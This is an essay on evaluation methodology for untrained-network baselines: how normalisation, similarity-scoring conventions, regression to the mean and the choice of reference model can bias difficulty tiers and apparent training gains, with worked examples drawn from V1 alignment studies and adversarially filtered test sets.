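The untrained ResNet-50 scores 0.95, higher than every trained network in the table. The researchers left its normalisation at the default values and excluded it from their counts, because setting those values from the test images would have exposed the control to data. They don't report a calibrated version, so it is unclear how much of the score comes from the missing normalisation. A probe on shrunken raw images scored 0.995, so a random network could also do well here just by passing the image through.

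Including the ResNet in the baseline can change the task's tier. The six untrained transformers average 0.57, which makes the task medium. Adding the ResNet raises the average to 0.63, which makes it easy.

Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, compared calibrated and uncalibrated versions of an untrained convolutional network with brain recordings. He calibrated the network by passing 50 batches of photographs through it to set its means and variances, without changing any weights. On one person's data, the similarity scores of the two untrained versions differed by 0.047, more than the 0.028 by which the uncalibrated version beat the trained network. With ridge regression, the two untrained versions differed by only 0.002.

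Calibration seems fairer when comparing a ResNet with a transformer, as long as the calibration images come from outside the test set. But calibration uses some data, though no labels, so the network's score no longer depends only on its design. Reporting both versions takes one more run per copy.

### Choices in the scoring

Leutenegger's study is also the clearest case where the scoring convention determines whether training appears to help. It concerns V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. In an earlier paper, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), he reported that an untrained network matched V1 better than the same network did after ordinary training.

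Both papers compare the network's responses to pairs of images with the brain's, using representational similarity analysis, which Chrupała and Alishahi applied to syntax trees. Leutenegger measured the difference between two responses as one minus their correlation.

This measure is sensitive to anything that all the patterns share. Suppose two images produce the responses (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) at four points in the brain, which have a correlation of 0. If every image also produces a common pattern of (5, −5, 5, −5), the recorded responses become (6, −6, 5, −5) and (5, −5, 6, −6), and their correlation rises to 0.98. The common pattern dominates, and the remaining differences between images depend largely on how strongly each image evokes that pattern.

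Rescaling each point's responses within a recording session removes the common pattern. The table gives the untrained network's similarity to V1 minus the trained network's for two public datasets of people looking at pictures, THINGS (three people) and NSD (eight people).

| Treatment of the brain responses | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Rescaled over all sessions | +0.030 | −0.012 |
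| Rescaled within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |
| Raw, with the network's units rescaled | +0.002 | −0.004 |

The earlier paper used THINGS and rescaled the responses over all sessions. Each person saw all 720 test images in a single session, so a pattern common to that session remained in the responses. Before loading the raw NSD data, Leutenegger wrote down a prediction that leaving the responses raw would produce the same advantage for untrained models in NSD. The advantage appeared in all eight people.

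With ridge regression, the trained network scored higher than the untrained one in both datasets. Ridge regression fits a separate constant for each point in the brain, which absorbs the common pattern. Ordinary linear probes also fit a constant, so this convention shouldn't affect tiers based on them, but it could easily affect tiers based on similarity scores.

The explanation has some gaps. Of the 88 predictions Leutenegger wrote down in advance and tested, 24 failed. In THINGS, the untrained network stayed ahead by 0.023 under a different distance measure that the common pattern can't affect. None of the networks is a good model of V1, since simple measurements of brightness and contrast predicted V1's responses better than any of them did.

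More random seeds wouldn't have exposed the problem, because every seed went through the same normalisation. In the earlier paper, the standard deviation of V1 scores across seeds was at most 0.006, far less than the untrained network's lead of 0.031, so the result looked stable.

The chance level for a probe score can be below 0. Leutenegger scored his ridge regressions by pooling predictions from all the cross-validation folds and correlating them with the true values. On this measure, a model that always predicted the training average scored −0.092. When a held-out fold contains high values, the remaining training data have a lower average, so the model's predictions are lowest for the folds with the highest values. A score of 0.05 stays at 0.05 after correction if the chance level is set at 0, but becomes 0.13 if it is set at −0.092.

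One remedy is to fix a main convention in advance and also report the alternatives. Leutenegger ran 28 distinct analyses of the THINGS data. The untrained network was clearly ahead in 5 and clearly behind in 9, and the other 14 were inconclusive. The drawback is that readers may not get a single answer.

### Sorting and scoring with the same random draw

If the same untrained score sets a task's tier and its gain, any error in that score affects both.

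Suppose every task in a suite has a true corrected untrained score of 0.20, and training raises each to 0.30. A single random draw measures half of the tasks 0.05 too low and half 0.05 too high. With a cut at 0.20, the results are:

| Tier | Measured untrained score | Trained score | Gain from the same draw | Average gain from new draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
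| Medium | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Training seems to help three times as much on the hard tasks, although the tasks are identical. The apparent difference is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be less extreme when repeated.

Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, describes how the same mistake has misled psychologists for over a century. Researchers picked participants who seemed unaware of a stimulus, then treated the same scores as proof that they were unaware. In his example, Englishmen's heights are measured with a typical error of 3 cm. The quarter who measure tallest have an average measured height of 188.3 cm but a true average of 187.2 cm, because men whose measurements came out too high are more likely to be in that group.

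Shanks gives a formula for the size of the effect. If $r$ is the correlation between two measurements, a case that is $z$ standard deviations from the average on one will be about $rz$ from the average on the other. For a tier with a measured average of $\bar{u}$ in a suite with an average of $m$, the gain is therefore too high by about

$$(1 - r)(m - \bar{u}).$$

Suppose true untrained scores vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the error from one random draw has a standard deviation of 0.05. Then $r$ is 0.94, and a hard tier 0.25 below the average has its gain overstated by about 0.015. The easy tier's gain is understated. The hard tier's bias is small, but it exceeds the average gain from pretraining on the EEG emotion task. With five draws, it falls to about 0.003.

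The bias also affects comparisons between architectures when one has noisier untrained scores, because it overstates that architecture's gain on hard tasks more. Suppose a reference pool contains a ResNet and a vision transformer, and the errors in the ResNet's untrained scores have twice the standard deviation of the transformer's. The ResNet's errors then account for four-fifths of the variance in the pooled error. If the pooled scores in the hard tier are 0.02 too low on average, the ResNet's gain will be overstated by 0.032 and the transformer's by only 0.008.

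Shanks recommends taking two independent measurements, one for selecting and the other for estimating. Here, researchers can use some seeds to set the tiers and different seeds to calculate the gains. If they split ten seeds in half, each estimate has a standard error about 40% larger than with all ten. They can recover some of the lost precision by swapping the halves and averaging the results, though a few tasks may change tier between the two runs.

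Separate seeds don't remove errors that come from the test examples, because every seed is scored on the same ones. These errors can be much larger than the variation between seeds. In Leutenegger's earlier paper, the scores for a later visual area varied by at most 0.002 across seeds, but the choice of images left a 95% interval of −0.014 to 0.004 on the difference between the untrained and trained networks. Splitting the test examples as well as the seeds would address both sources of error, but new labelled data are usually harder to get than new seeds.

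### Using a competitor as the reference

A reference model that is also in the comparison creates a different bias, which would remain even with perfect measurements. Suppose A and B are equally good overall but have opposite strengths, with these corrected scores:

| | Tasks 1 and 2 | Tasks 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrained | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B, untrained | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| A, trained | 0.40 | 0.80 |
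| B, trained | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The hard tier consists of the tasks on which the reference model scores poorly, so changing the reference can reverse the comparison. If model A is the reference, tasks 1 and 2 are hard, and model B beats A on the hard tier by 0.80 to 0.40, but if B is the reference, A wins the hard tier by the same margin.

Comparing gains doesn't reliably remove this bias. In the table, both architectures gain 0.30 on every task. But if training brought both to 0.80 on every task and A were the reference, A would gain 0.70 on the hard tasks and B only 0.30. So the bias can work against the reference model when we compare trained scores and in its favour when we compare gains.

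In the particle-detector study, counting tracks in boron data is the only hard task when the untrained ResNet is the baseline. The trained PointNet beats the trained ResNet on that task by 0.899 to 0.627. When the untrained PointNet is the baseline, no task counts as hard.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured a similar bias on a larger scale. They made language tests harder by removing the questions that were easy for a chosen model, the adversary. They fine-tuned the adversary on part of the training data and trained many simple classifiers on its representations. They then removed every question that enough of the classifiers answered correctly, and repeated the process until few more questions dropped out. They did this with 18 adversaries and ranked all 18 models on each resulting test.

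Harder tests gave less stable rankings. On a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test. On the questions left after filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, and chance is about 33%. The scores were so close together that a few questions could change a model's rank.

The filtering also hurt the adversary more than the other models. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when its own pretrained version was used for the filtering, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which already ranked at or near the bottom. Phang and colleagues therefore advise against using the adversary to measure how hard the new test is.

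The bias in probe tiers is probably smaller than the bias from choosing individual questions with a fine-tuned adversary. An untrained network has much less in common with its trained version than a fine-tuned adversary does, and sorting whole tasks is a coarser form of selection. But the ResNet and PointNet results show that the bias can still be large when two architectures process the input very differently.

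Pooling several untrained networks reduces the bias because the difficulty ratings don't depend on a single design. In the example of A and B, pooling puts all four tasks in the medium tier, where the trained networks tie. This is fair to both, but it hides that each is weak on half of the tasks. Pooling also requires untrained copies of every design in the pool.

Another option is to set the tiers using only architectures other than the two being compared. This works best if their close relatives are excluded too, since one ResNet is likely to share another's weaknesses. However, tiers based on unrelated designs may be a poor guide to what is hard for the networks being compared. Comparing six architectures in pairs would also require fifteen sets of tiers, so it is simpler to choose a few outside designs once and use them for every comparison.

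Neither method helps with unreliable labels. Phang and colleagues found that stronger adversaries left more questions on which human annotators disagreed. Poorly labelled tasks could similarly end up in the hard tier, whichever networks are used to define it. Detecting this requires repeated labelling or some other way to estimate the highest score the labels allow.

### Tasks near a boundary

Even with a well-chosen baseline, some tasks score close to a cutoff between tiers. To handle these tasks, researchers can resample the seeds and test examples many times, recalculate the corrected scores and count how often each task falls in each tier. A task at 0.63 with a standard error of 0.03 would fall in the easy tier in about 84% of the resamples and in the medium tier in 16%. Researchers can then report these shares or use them as weights when averaging within tiers.

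Resampling the test examples takes little compute because it reuses the stored predictions. But it leaves some tasks without a definite tier, which makes the results harder to summarise. With only two or three seeds, the shares are also unreliable.

Repeating the analysis with different cuts shows whether a conclusion depends on them. In the six-task worked example, moving the lower cut from 0.2 to 0.35 adds tasks 3 and 4 to the hard tier, which shrinks B's lead in that tier from 0.065 to less than 0.003. Trying several cuts takes almost no computation, but it gives researchers more chances to pick a favourable result unless they choose the cuts in advance.

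A plot avoids cuts between tiers. Each task is a point, with the reference model's untrained score on the horizontal axis and the difference between the two trained scores on the vertical axis. For the worked example, the plot would show A ahead by 0.05 or 0.06 on the four tasks with untrained scores of 0.28 or more, and B ahead by 0.06 and 0.07 on the two tasks near zero. The lead changes somewhere between untrained scores of 0.03 and 0.28, but the exact point is unknown because the suite has no tasks in that range.

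When gains are plotted against untrained scores, random error alone makes the points slope downwards, because the untrained score is on the horizontal axis and is also subtracted on the vertical one. Using different seeds for the two axes removes the part of this slope that comes from the random weights. Error in the horizontal scores will still flatten any real trend, by a factor of $r$ for a straight line, so the plot needs enough seeds to keep that error small.
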